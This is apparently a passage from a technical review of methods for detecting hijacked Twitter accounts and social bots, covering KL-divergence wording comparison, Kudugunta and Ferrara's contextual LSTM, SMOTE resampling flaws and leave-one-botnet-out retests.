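The measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in one set of tweets and *Q*(*w*) its share in the other, then

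D(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × log(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)),

where the sum covers every word that occurs in either set. The result is 0 if the shares are identical, and it grows as they move apart. A word that is missing from the second set would cause a division by zero, so Seyler and colleagues first add one to every word's count in both sets.

Suppose that an account uses only three words. Outside the chosen period, "goal" occurs five times and "tonight" twice. Inside it, "tonight" occurs twice and "free" five times. Adding one to each count gives both sets a total of ten:

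| Word | Count outside | Count inside | *P* (outside) | *Q* (inside) | *P* × log(*P*/*Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| tonight | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| free | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.18 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.90. If the period had contained "goal" four times and "tonight" three times, the divergence would have been 0.02.

A random period will rarely coincide with the attack. If it includes tweets from both the attacker and the owner, the two sets become more alike and the divergence falls. The method therefore relies on hijacked accounts having a higher divergence on average. In a trial with 495 accounts, the average was about 0.1 higher for hijacked accounts in which half the tweets came from someone else.

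That gap is small compared with the sampling error. With fewer than 50 random periods per account, the mean squared error could exceed 0.06, or a typical error of about 0.25. It was close to zero with more than 100 periods, but the main experiments used 50.

### Simulated hijackings as training data

Seyler and colleagues had no public dataset of hijacked accounts, so they made their own. They started with 99,912 very active Twitter users who had posted 129 million tweets, about 1,300 each. They gave each account a 50% chance of a simulated hijacking, in which they replaced a run of consecutive tweets with an equally long run from another user chosen at random. They then trained the classifier on nine tenths of the accounts and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every account.

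In the results below, the false positive rates follow from the other figures:

| Share of tweets replaced | Accuracy | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 68% | 8% |
| 25% | 75% | 82% | 63% | 14% |
| 10% | 65% | 69% | 56% | 25% |
| 5% | 59% | 60% | 52% | 35% |
| Random, 5–50% | 75% | 81% | 61% | 14% |

The method is not much use when the attacker has written only 5% of the tweets, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. For an account with 1,300 tweets, 5% is still 65 tweets, so the method has no realistic chance of detecting a single false news report.

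Seyler and colleagues suggest that 90% precision could be enough for a system that alerts users. But that figure is based on half of all accounts being hijacked, and they acknowledge that the real share is much lower. Attackers hijacked about 8% of Twitter accounts over ten months in 2013. At that rate, the figures in the last row would give a precision of about 27%.

Seyler and colleagues added the features of their rebuilt COMPA, which had no data on the app, but accuracy on the random mixture rose only from 74% to 75%. Adding Doc2Vec, which uses a neural network to summarise a text as a list of numbers, helped more, and the combination reached 87% with half the tweets replaced.

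The method did much worse on real hijackings. Seyler and colleagues trained it on simulated attacks in 70% of the accounts and ran it on the other 30%, which they had left unchanged. They then read the tweets of the 20 accounts that it rated most likely to be hijacked. Only one had been hijacked. Of the others, five were news accounts, four were spam accounts, two were bots that retweeted others, seven belonged to ordinary users, and one was an account they couldn't classify.

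An attacker had used that account to send nearly the same message to different users hundreds of times, each time with one of two suspicious links. The posts then returned to the owner's usual topics. Finding this account was a success for a classifier trained without any real attacks, but a search for repeated text or a link check might have found it too.

Seyler and colleagues expect training on real cases to give better results, which seems likely. The "attacker" in their simulation is an ordinary person talking about something else, so the classifier learns to recognise a mixture of subjects, much like the mixture in a news account that covers an election and then the Olympics.

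### New interests, shared accounts and short histories

Switching to a new phone app affects COMPA far more than taking up a new hobby. The wording method ignores the app, but it may mistake someone who has a baby and stops tweeting about football for a different author. It also treats related words such as "goal" and "goals" as entirely separate, and *Compromised account detection using authorship verification* (2022) criticises it for ignoring such similarities.

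Several people can share an account without COMPA flagging it if they all post through the same app, as many newsrooms do. Differences in their style or subject can still raise the divergence in wording. This may be one reason news accounts, which include some of the most predictable accounts under COMPA, were so common among the wording method's false alarms.

Short histories are a problem for both methods. Seyler and colleagues tested only very active users, and adding one to every word count distorts the results when there is little text. Suppose an account has a vocabulary of 5,000 words and the chosen period contains 200 words. The adjustment adds 5,000 to the total, so added counts make up 96% of the resulting distribution. The divergence then depends more on how short the period is than on who wrote the tweets. This may also explain why the maximum divergence reached only 59% accuracy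 on its own in the simulations, while the minimum reached 76%.

COMPA can check a single message before it is published. The wording method works only after the attacker has posted a lot, but it needs no data besides the text.

### Recognising a change of author

Both methods are now historical, and more recent work has looked for better ways to tell whether the same person wrote two texts. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) gave language models 20 of a person's tweets and asked whether that person had also written other tweets. The person had written half of them. When the other half came from random users, GPT-4 achieved an average F1 score of 0.94 and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 0.85. When the other half covered similar topics to the person's own tweets, the scores fell to 0.80 and 0.66.

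This suggests that simulations using a random user's tweets make hijackings look too easy to detect. An attacker who stayed on the owner's usual subjects would be harder to catch. Newer models may do better than these two, but an error rate near 20% per tweet would be far too high for routine monitoring.

Topic has a similar effect in tests of detecting where one author stops and another begins. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, name detecting account hijacking as one use for their system. It converts each sentence into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and style, then classifies pairs of neighbouring sentences. They tested it on data from PAN, a long-running competition, in which each document consists of joined Reddit comments. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the organisers began controlling for topic changes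 in 2023.

Their best F1 score on the Reddit comments was 0.96 when the topics varied, and 0.84 when the authors discussed the same topic in a similar style. On stories about existing fictional characters, the scores were 1.00 and 0.77. Sung and colleagues suspect that systems do well on the Reddit data partly by learning which words mark the transition between comments. The test also differs from monitoring an account because every document has several authors, while most accounts have one.

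A detector for real accounts also has to find when the author changed. *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines* (2023) describes a more direct method than trying random periods. The method tracks many features of style across an account's tweets, looks for an abrupt change in each, and reports a new author if enough features changed. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020) compares the tweets before and after a change of username.

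These methods could also help detect bought accounts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) gives the example of an account with six years of quiet posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. It suggests that this change would be detectable even if the account's age and other metadata looked normal, but does not test this.

An account's wording is becoming easier to fake. Davoudi and colleagues also had language models write tweets in the style of 12 people, using 50 of each person's real tweets as examples. The participants knew the tweets were artificial but said they would probably or definitely have written 44 of the 60 from Gemini. An attacker who can read an account's history could do the same. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) trains a separate model on each sender's emails to catch impersonators,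 but still recommends combining the result with signals from outside the text.

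## The contextual LSTM: classifying a single tweet from its words and counts

The wording method needs a large part of an account's history because it compares the account's tweets with each other. A neural network can instead learn from millions of tweets by other accounts and then classify a single tweet. In *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection*, Kudugunta and Ferrara (2018) did this with an LSTM that reads the words of a tweet, followed by a small network that also takes in six counts, such as the number of retweets. They call the combination a contextual LSTM. It classified about 96% of tweets correctly, but the bots date from 2014 or earlier, and parts of the test probably made classification easier than it would be on a live platform.

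Classifying tweets rather than accounts also provides far more training examples, and neural networks usually need a lot of them. The 8,386 accounts in the data had posted nearly 12 million tweets.

### Word vectors

A neural network calculates with numbers, so each word first has to become a list of numbers. The simplest list has one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 1.2 million words, each list would be 1.2 million numbers long. Any two lists would also be equally far apart, so they wouldn't show that "cheap" is closer in meaning to "inexpensive" than to "giraffe".

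A word vector is a much shorter list, often of 50 to 200 numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Some differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "kitten" from the one for "cat" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "puppy" from "dog".

Kudugunta and Ferrara used vectors from GloVe, a method that starts by counting how often any two words occur near each other in a large collection of text. *WOVe* (2021) uses a window of ten words on either side as an example and explains that a neighbour *d* words away adds 1/*d* to the count. In "free gift card today", "free" and "gift" add 1 to the count for their pair, "free" and "card" add 1/2, and "free" and "today" add 1/3.

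GloVe then looks for vectors that reproduce these counts. In the notation of *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), it tries to satisfy

**w**ᵢ · **w̃**ₖ + *b*ᵢ + *b̃*ₖ ≈ log *N*ᵢₖ

for every pair of words that occur together. *N*ᵢₖ is the count for words *i* and *k*, **w**ᵢ is the vector for word *i*, and **w̃**ₖ is a second vector that represents word *k* as a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results. The two *b* terms allow for some words being common everywhere. If "free" and "complimentary" have much the same neighbours, their vectors have to be similar for the formula to hold for both.

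Stanford NLP distributes word vectors that it trained on 2 billion tweets. They cover 1.2 million words and come in lengths of 25, 50, 100 and 200 numbers. Kudugunta and Ferrara tried all four lengths.

### How an LSTM reads a tweet

Averaging the vectors of all the words in a tweet would lose their order. An LSTM goes through them one at a time and updates two lists of numbers after each word: a memory *c* and an output *h*. If *x*ₜ is the vector of word number *t*, the usual equations are:

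| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | *f*ₜ = σ(*U*f *x*ₜ + *W*f *h*ₜ₋₁) |
| Input gate | *i*ₜ = σ(*U*i *x*ₜ + *W*i *h*ₜ₋₁) |
| New memory | *c*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × tanh(*U*c *x*ₜ + *W*c *h*ₜ₋₁) |
| Output gate | *o*ₜ = σ(*U*o *x*ₜ + *W*o *h*ₜ₋₁) |
| New output | *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ × tanh(*c*ₜ) |

Each *U* and *W* is a table of weights. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. (Most versions also add a constant inside each bracket.)

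Each gate multiplies a value by a number between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate how much of the new word's contribution to add, and the output gate how much of the memory to pass on. Suppose one position in the memory holds 0.8, and the next word produces a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a contribution of −0.4. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. If the output gate is 0.7, the output is 0.7 × tanh(0.52) = 0.33.

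Older recurrent networks overwrite their whole state at every word, so the influence of early words tends to fade. In an LSTM, a forget gate close to 1 can carry a value nearly unchanged from the first word to the last.

The weights start out random. Training repeatedly runs labelled tweets through the network, compares its predictions with the labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. What each position in the memory stands for is a result of this training, not something a person chooses.

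### One tweet's path through the network

Take an invented tweet: "CHECK out these 3 novels [link] #kindle @anna". The contextual LSTM processes it as follows:

1. It replaces links, hashtags, mentions and numbers with general tags and puts everything into lower case. It also adds a tag after any word in capitals or with letters repeated more than twice, and replaces common emojis with one of five tags. The example becomes "check ALLCAPS out these NUMBER novels URL HASHTAG USER".
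2. It looks up the GloVe vector for each of these nine items.
3. The LSTM reads the nine vectors in order. Its output after the last one is a list of 32 numbers, which stands for the text of the whole tweet.
4. The network appends six counts: retweets, replies, favourites, hashtags, links and mentions. If the tweet has two favourites but no retweets or replies, the counts are 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The list now has 38 numbers.
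5. A layer of 128 units processes the list. Each unit adds up the 38 numbers with its own weights and replaces a negative result with 0. A layer of 64 units does the same with the 128 results.
6. A final output indicates whether the tweet came from a bot or a human.

The LSTM's memory starts afresh with every tweet, so the network can't learn anything from the order of an account's tweets.

During training, the network also makes an auxiliary prediction directly from the 32 text numbers, before the counts come in. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

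total loss = 0.8 × loss of the final output + 0.2 × loss of the auxiliary output.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer. If the tweet came from a bot, and the final output gives "bot" a probability of 0.9 while the auxiliary output gives it 0.6, the losses are 0.11 and 0.51, and the weighted total is 0.19. The auxiliary term forces the LSTM to learn to make useful predictions by itself, even when the counts would be enough to classify the tweet. Kudugunta and Ferrara don't report results without this term, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

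Apart from the word vectors, this is a small network. With vectors of 50 numbers and a standard LSTM, it has about 24,000 weights.

### Accounts and tweets in the data

The data come from Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*. Kudugunta and Ferrara used the human accounts and the three groups of "social spambots", which had been built to look like real people:

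| Group | Accounts | Tweets | Tweets per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3,474 | 8,377,522 | 2,411 |
| Retweeters of a candidate for mayor of Rome | 991 | 1,610,176 | 1,625 |
| Promoters of the Talnts app | 3,457 | 428,542 | 124 |
| Advertisers of products on Amazon | 464 | 1,418,626 | 3,057 |
| All bots | 4,912 | 3,457,344 | 704 |

Bots post only 29.2% of the tweets, so labeling every tweet "human" would be right 70.8% of the time. The bot groups also contribute very unequal numbers of tweets. The Talnts accounts make up 70% of the bots but post only 12% of the bots' tweets, so a network could do badly on them without losing much accuracy.

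Cresci and colleagues collected accounts that had retweeted the candidate, used the hashtag #TALNTS or posted suspicious Amazon links. They then compared the accounts with each other by hand and kept those they could confirm as bots, which included only half of the candidate's retweeters. To collect human accounts, they sent questions to Twitter users and kept those who answered sensibly.

Every tweet gets the label of its account, whatever the tweet contains. Most of the Talnts accounts' tweets were harmless, and the retweeters mainly posted quotations, songs and YouTube videos. If a person and a bot posted the same quotation, the two tweets would have different labels.

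### Results for single tweets

| Input | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six counts | Random forest | 80.42% |
| Text, vectors of 50 numbers | LSTM | 95.53% |
| Text and counts, vectors of 25 numbers | Contextual LSTM | 95.67% |
| Text and counts, vectors of 50 numbers | Contextual LSTM | 96.18% |
| Text and counts, vectors of 100 numbers | Contextual LSTM | 96.18% |
| Text and counts, vectors of 200 numbers | Contextual LSTM | 96.33% |

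The random forest was the best of four standard classifiers that used only the counts. Its accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than you would get by always answering "human". The text is much more informative, and adding the counts to it helps only a little.

Kudugunta and Ferrara conclude that the metadata reduce the error rate by nearly 20%. This figure seems to compare the text-only network, which had an error rate of 4.47%, with the best contextual LSTM, which had an error rate of 3.67%, a reduction of 18%. But the text-only network used vectors of 50 numbers and the best contextual LSTM used 200, so some of the improvement may come from the longer vectors. When both networks use 50 numbers, the error rate falls from 4.47% to 3.82%, a reduction of about 15%. Kudugunta and Ferrara do not report a text-only result with 200 numbers or how much the scores vary across repeated training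 runs of the same network.

They also tried to find out what the LSTM had learned by plotting its 32 outputs. One output centred on about −0.6 for bots' tweets and on 0 for humans', and most of the others also differed between the two groups. The plots confirm that the network separates the groups, but they don't show which words or habits it relies on. A moderator can see from a Tangram template why it matched a tweet, but can't get a comparable explanation from the LSTM's 32 outputs.

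### SMOTE and the 99.81% result for accounts

The best accuracy for whole accounts, 99.81%, came from AdaBoost, a standard method that trains a series of simple classifiers, each giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. It used only ten items from the profile, with no tweets and no LSTM: five counts, such as followers and total tweets, and five yes-or-no items, such as whether Twitter had verified the account. The abstract, however, claims nearly perfect accuracy for whole accounts with the "same architecture".

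Before training, Kudugunta and Ferrara balanced the data with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (*SMOTE*, 2002) designed the method for data in which one class is so rare that a classifier can do well by ignoring it, such as mammograms in which 98% of the pixels are normal.

SMOTE takes a real example *x* from the rarer class, picks one of its nearest neighbours *y* from the same class and creates a new example at a random point between them:

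new example = *x* + λ(*y* − *x*), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Chawla and colleagues illustrate this with the points (6, 4) and (4, 3). If λ is 0.5, the new example is (5, 3.5). They found that a decision tree drew narrow boundaries around each rare example when those examples were copied, and broader regions when artificial examples were added instead.

Bots are the minority among the tweets but make up 59% of the accounts, so at account level SMOTE would create about 1,440 artificial human accounts. Unless the software rounds the results, some of these would have impossible profiles. For example, an account generated halfway between a verified and an unverified one would be half verified, and a classifier could use that value to identify it as "human" with certainty. Chawla and colleagues proposed a separate version of SMOTE for data that mix numbers and categories, but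 Kudugunta and Ferrara don't mention using it.

Kudugunta and Ferrara combined SMOTE with one of two cleaning methods. Edited nearest neighbours (ENN) removes examples surrounded mainly by the other class. The milder method, Tomek links, removes examples only where two from opposite classes are each other's nearest neighbour. They got the 99.81% result with ENN.

Without any of this, a random forest already classified 98.39% of accounts correctly. That is less impressive than it sounds, because *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reached 98% on the full 2017 collection, which includes older kinds of bots, by checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters. An automated account had replied to people who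 tweeted about an earthquake, and those who answered became the "genuine" users.

Answering the earthquake question requires an account's whole history, so the question can't explain the LSTM's success on single tweets. But it shows that the human accounts were not a random sample of Twitter users.

### Signs that the test data were resampled

Artificial examples belong only in the training data. If researchers apply SMOTE before they separate the training and test data, an artificial example in one part may lie between two real examples in the other, so the test partly measures how well the classifier memorized its training data. If they also apply ENN to the test data, they remove the hardest cases from it.

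Kudugunta and Ferrara don't say when they resampled, but their scores give a strong hint. They report an accuracy and an AUC for every classifier. A program that receives only a classifier's yes-or-no answers, not its scores, will calculate the AUC as

(true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2,

where the true negative rate is the share of human tweets classified correctly. If exactly half of the test examples are bots, this is the same as the accuracy. For the four tweet classifiers that used SMOTE and Tomek links, the two figures never differ by more than 0.0001. The random forest, for example, had an accuracy of 0.7747 and an AUC of 0.7748. Without resampling, its figures were 0.8042 and 0.7765.

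The most likely explanation is that bot examples made up half of the test set, although bots had posted only 29% of the real tweets. That would mean SMOTE had been applied to the test data too.

This would also explain the results for tweet metadata. The classifiers reached about 77% with SMOTE and Tomek links, but 90% to 92% with SMOTE and ENN. Kudugunta and Ferrara suggest that ENN works well because bots' tweets have very similar metadata. But cleaning the training data can't add information to six small counts. Many humans and bots will have tweets with the same counts, and no classifier can tell those apart. The jump is much easier to explain if ENN removed such tweets from the test data.

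*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 37% of studies that apply SMOTE make this mistake of resampling the whole dataset before splitting it. The paper cites more than 20 studies on predicting premature births that reported nearly perfect scores, which fell sharply when the data were split first. In the paper's own tests with random forests and gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, SMOTE made no significant difference to the AUC. The improvement from 98.39% to 99.81% for accounts is therefore probably weak evidence of how well the classifier would do on new accounts.

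None of this directly affects the contextual LSTM, because Kudugunta and Ferrara say they did not oversample its metadata. SMOTE could only have produced sets of counts anyway, not tweets for the LSTM to process.

### False alarms among human tweets

The same reading of the AUC makes it possible to recover the error rates of the contextual LSTM, which Kudugunta and Ferrara don't report separately. If the test tweets had the same mix as the full data, then for the best version

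0.708 × TNR + 0.292 × TPR = 0.9633 and (TNR + TPR) / 2 = 0.9643,

where TNR is the true negative rate. The solution is a true positive rate of 96.7% and a false positive rate of 3.8%. For the text-only network, the same calculation gives 96.0% and 4.7%.

At these rates, about 91% of the tweets that the best version flagged would have come from bots. The reported precision of 0.96 is higher, probably because it averages the precision for bots with the precision for humans. The precision for bots would fall to 74% on a platform where bots posted 10% of the tweets, and to 20% if they posted 1%.

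A person who posts 100 tweets would have about four of them flagged on average. Kudugunta and Ferrara suggest looking for accounts with large numbers of flagged tweets, which would remove many of these false alarms. If the network flags 97 of a typical bot's 100 tweets and only 4 of a typical person's, a threshold of 50 would separate them easily. But the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across people. Someone who mostly shares links to books may have half their tweets flagged, and pooling the tweets would then misclassify the account as a bot.

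### The same accounts and texts in training and testing

A fair test should use accounts that the network hasn't trained on. Kudugunta and Ferrara don't report how they divided the tweets. If they split them at random, nearly every account had tweets in both the training and test sets. With an average of 2,411 tweets per human, the network could learn that certain subjects, names and phrases belong to human accounts, then recognise the same people in the test. On a platform, most tweets come from accounts that aren't in the training data.

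Dividing the data by account would solve this problem, but copies of the same tweet could still end up in both the training and test data. Whenever the candidate in Rome posted a tweet, the bots that supported him retweeted it within minutes. If all 991 did so and 80% of the accounts went into the training data, the network would train on about 793 copies of the retweet and be tested on the other 198. It could classify all of those correctly by memorizing the text. Removing duplicates would help, but it would be safer to keep one whole group of bots for testing, because bots from the same campaign also share subjects and phrasing.

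There is some reason to suspect that the network relied on such repetition. Paid crowdsourcing workers who looked at the profiles and timelines of accounts from this group recognised only 8% of the bots. The text-only LSTM had far less information about each account, yet it classified 95.53% of tweets correctly. It may have picked up on subtle features of language that people overlook, but a simpler explanation is that, unlike the workers, it had trained on tweets from the same campaign. Existing detectors performed worse than their developers had reported when tested on other collections, such as *TwiBot-20* (Feng, Wan and Wang, 2021).

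Language could be another shortcut. The tweets from the campaign in Rome were in Italian, and Kudugunta and Ferrara don't report how many of the human tweets were. If few were, the network could have classified many of the campaign's tweets correctly from their language alone.

### Counts that start at zero

Three of the six counts (hashtags, links and mentions) are available as soon as someone posts a tweet. The other three, which count retweets, replies and favourites, start at zero. The tweets in the collection were often years old, so those three had long since stopped changing.

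A platform that wanted to block a bot's tweet before anyone read it would therefore have to give the network three zeros. Kudugunta and Ferrara didn't test this. The network may have learned that tweets nobody responds to tend to come from bots, in which case every new tweet would look more suspicious than it should. Waiting a day would give more realistic counts, but by then most of the people who would click on a spam link would already have done so. An operator with a thousand accounts can also use them to retweet and favourite the bot's tweets.

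The counts of hashtags, links and mentions add little, because the text already contains a tag for each one. Most of the 15% reduction in errors probably comes from the other three counts, which only build up after the tweet is posted. For checking tweets before publication, the text-only accuracy of 95.53% is a better guide than the 96.33% achieved with the counts.

### What the tags leave out

Preprocessing replaces every link with the same tag, so the LSTM can't distinguish a link to a phishing page from a link to a newspaper. "Have you read this?" followed by either link becomes the same input. This replacement removes all the evidence that WarningBird and Monarch use, such as redirects, shared servers and the contents of the page.

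The tags help because most links and usernames are too rare to have useful word vectors, and a network that memorised particular addresses would fail as soon as the operator changed them. The tags also hide #TALNTS, the hashtag Cresci and colleagues used to find the Talnts bots. A network that could read it could have identified those bots by the hashtag alone. A platform could keep the tags and add the result of a link check as a seventh number alongside the counts.

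The tags don't remove every clue of this kind. The Amazon bots got into the collection because they posted links, so the presence of the link tag helps identify them.

### Reading in both directions without metadata

*Twitter Bot Detection Using Bidirectional Long Short-term Memory Neural Networks* (Wei and Nguyen, 2020) leaves out the counts. Wei and Nguyen describe their system as the first to detect Twitter bots using a recurrent network and word vectors, without information about an account's profile, contacts or past behavior. Kudugunta and Ferrara's text-only LSTM met that description two years earlier, but Wei and Nguyen's network is larger and reads each text in both directions.

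An ordinary LSTM processes each word without information about the words that follow. At "read" in "read this fascinating novel", it can't yet distinguish an advertisement from a remark about an email. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second LSTM that processes the words in reverse, so it has already processed "novel", "fascinating" and "this" when it reaches "read". For each word, the network joins the outputs of the two LSTMs into one longer list.

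Wei and Nguyen stacked three such layers of 200 units each, with each layer after the first reading the outputs of the one before it. They used the 200-number GloVe vectors and kept them fixed during training. All words without a GloVe vector share a single vector, which the network learns. Links, hashtags and mentions again become tags. Unlike in the usual LSTM cells, the gates can use the memory *c* directly as well as the output *h*.

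They used the same 3,474 humans but only two of the three groups of bots, the retweeters in Rome and the Amazon advertisers. Each test set combined one group with an equal number of humans:

| | Rome retweeters | Amazon advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 991 | 464 |
| Humans | 991 | 464 |
| True positive rate | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| False positive rate | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Precision | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 92.9% |

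The accuracy for the Rome bots is slightly inconsistent with the other figures. With equal numbers of bots and humans, it should be the average of 97.6% and 93.5%, which is about 95.6%.

These results aren't directly comparable with Kudugunta and Ferrara's. Wei and Nguyen write that their approach focuses on tweets, but they define their error rates in terms of accounts. The figures also fit accounts better. If the unit were the tweet, bots would make up only 40% of the first test set, and the precision would be about 91%. Wei and Nguyen don't explain how the network combines an account's tweets to classify the account. If it uses all of them, it has much more information than the contextual LSTM, and a false positive rate above 6% is worse than it would be for single tweets, because each false positive is a person whom a platform might suspend.

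It is also unclear what the network trained on. The two test sets contain all 1,455 bots in the data, and Wei and Nguyen describe no separate training set. They may have trained it on some of each group's tweets and tested it on the rest, which would raise the same problem of repeated accounts and texts.

Wei and Nguyen compare their scores with those of earlier detectors. The best of these, by Cresci and colleagues, writes each account's actions as a string of letters and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. It was 97.6% accurate on the Rome bots and 92.9% accurate on the Amazon bots, so the neural network did no better overall. The neural network's advantage is that nobody had to decide in advance which actions to record. The comparison with a detector by Chao Yang and colleagues, which found only 17% of the Rome bots, is less fair because that detector had trained on spammers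 from about 2009, while the neural network had probably trained on tweets from the Rome campaign itself.

The most frequent words in the data suggest what a text-only network can learn. The Amazon bots often wrote "check", "awesome", "read" and "fascinating", while the humans wrote "love", "haha", "lol" and "happy birthday". Most tweets in a sample of 100 from the bots contained links, which were rare in the humans' tweets. With differences this large, a network can do well by learning to recognise advertisements, but it would then also flag a real author promoting a new book and would tend to miss a bot that wished people a happy birthday.

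## Retests of text classifiers on bots they were not trained on

The contextual LSTM's high scores don't show how well it would detect a botnet missing from its training data. Researchers can test this by keeping a whole botnet out of training. In such tests, detectors from before 2025 mostly scored far below their published results, partly because of the standard collections of labelled accounts.

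### Leaving out one botnet

In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) introduced the "leave one botnet out" test. They gathered over 1.5 million bots in about 20 groups, including accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels, fake followers bought online, and the three groups of spambots that Kudugunta and Ferrara used to train the LSTM. To find human accounts, they started from one real user and traced chains of follows up to four steps out, assuming that people rarely follow bots.

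They described each account with 30 measures, such as its number of followers, how many different hashtags it used and how much its recent tweets resembled each other. None of these depends on what the words mean. Their best classifier was 97.8% accurate when the training data included examples of every group. For the main test, they took 500 accounts from each of the larger groups and an equal number of humans, and left one group out of training at a time. The classifier flagged an average of 57.5% of the accounts in the left-out group, over 13 groups.

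They compare this with an accuracy of 94.3% when the missing group is put back. But that figure hardly varies from group to group, so it probably describes the whole test set, humans included. Another of their experiments gives a fairer comparison. It measures the share of the missing group that the classifier flags as the training data gain examples of that group:

| Group left out | No examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
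|---|---|---|---|
| "Bursty" bots, which tweeted spam links right after sign-up | 97.4% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Bots caught with decoy accounts | 80.0% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Star Wars bots | 59.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Spammers of job offers | 4.0% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Older spambots | 1.7% | 49.4% | 81.6% |
| Promoters of the Talnts app | 0.8% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Average of 13 groups | 58% | 83% | 92% |

The Talnts promoters are the most extreme case. A classifier that trained and tested on this group alone was 99.5% accurate, so the accounts were easy to distinguish from people, but training on the other botnets didn't help at all. (Echeverría and colleagues describe the group as the retweeters of the candidate in Rome, but its 3,320 accounts fit only the Talnts group.)

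The table also shows that someone who has found 32 accounts from a new botnet can often find most of the rest, much as Tangram could build a template from a small sample. The bots caught with decoys are an exception, possibly because they belonged to many operators and had few habits in common.

The average of 58% may be too high. One group of 721 fake followers is as large as three other groups of fake followers combined (33, 64 and 624), so it probably contains the same accounts. When the group of 624 was left out of the training data, most of its accounts would then still have been there as part of the group of 721. Without these two groups, the average in the main test falls from 57.5% to 52%. The test also doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of people, because all the human accounts came from the same search.

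Botometer also did worse on bots it was not trained on. It gave a score above 0.5 to 99% of the Talnts promoters, which were in its training data, but to under 3% of the "bursty" bots, which were not.

### Adding the text of the posts

A classifier that reads the posts might recognise unfamiliar bots that counts alone can't. Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022), in *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, tested this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 20 of the same groups. Their system has four parts:

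1. BERTweet, a language model that had already learned from a large number of English tweets, turns each of an account's tweets into 768 numbers. A simple recurrent network reads these tweet by tweet and summarises the account in 16 numbers.
2. A second network condenses 33 measures of behaviour, such as the share of retweets or the average number of replies received, into 32 numbers.
3. A third network does the same with the same 33 measures, but looks at small groups of neighbouring measures at a time.
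4. A final network combines the 80 numbers and classifies the account.

The recurrent network can use the whole series, whereas the contextual LSTM's memory resets with every tweet. Reubold and colleagues also tried an LSTM for this step, but the simpler network consistently did better. They left out the length of the username and the profile description because these are more likely to identify a particular botnet than bots in general.

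They tested on equal numbers of humans and bots from the missing group:

| Group left out | Accuracy, measures of behaviour only | Accuracy, full system | True positive rate, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Wars bots | 60.1% | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Talnts promoters | 87.1% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| Fake followers from one seller | 69.8% | 75.7% | 61.9% |
| Bots that attacked Ben Nimmo in 2017 | 80.7% | 75.4% | 61.2% |
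| Average of 20 groups | 71.9% | 88.6% | 85.6% |

The average is much better than in the 2018 test, though by less than Reubold and colleagues suggest. They compare their 88.6%, which includes humans, with the earlier classifier's 56.5%, which covers only bots. For the 11 groups in both studies, the true positive rate was 85.6% for the new system and 56.5% for the earlier one. The new system's average precision of 90.5% implies that it also flagged about 9% of the humans. With every botnet in training, the 2018 classifier flagged only 1% of humans in the larger dataset, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more accounts of every kind. If one account in ten were a bot, about half of the accounts the new system flagged would belong to people.

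It's unclear how much of the gain comes from the text, because the full system adds both the text and the third network to the simpler system in the table. Versions that used only text did worst in preliminary tests. Reubold and colleagues think that tweet content matters most for social spambots and hardly at all for the Star Wars bots. But accuracy on the Star Wars bots rose by 35 percentage points, so if they are right, the third network must account for much of the improvement. The additions also made detection slightly worse for the bots that attacked Nimmo and for a similar group that attacked another journalist, Brian Krebs.

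### Tracing the 59.59% result for the LSTM

TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 are large collections that researchers often use to compare detectors. A benchmark site lists an accuracy of 59.59% on TwiBot-20 for Kudugunta and Ferrara's method, far below the 96% they reported for single tweets. The site gives no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from the paper *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which rebuilt 35 detection methods and tested them on nine collections. It reports 59.6% for this method on TwiBot-20, 65.9% on TwiBot-22 and 75.3% on an older collection, where the site lists 75.33%.

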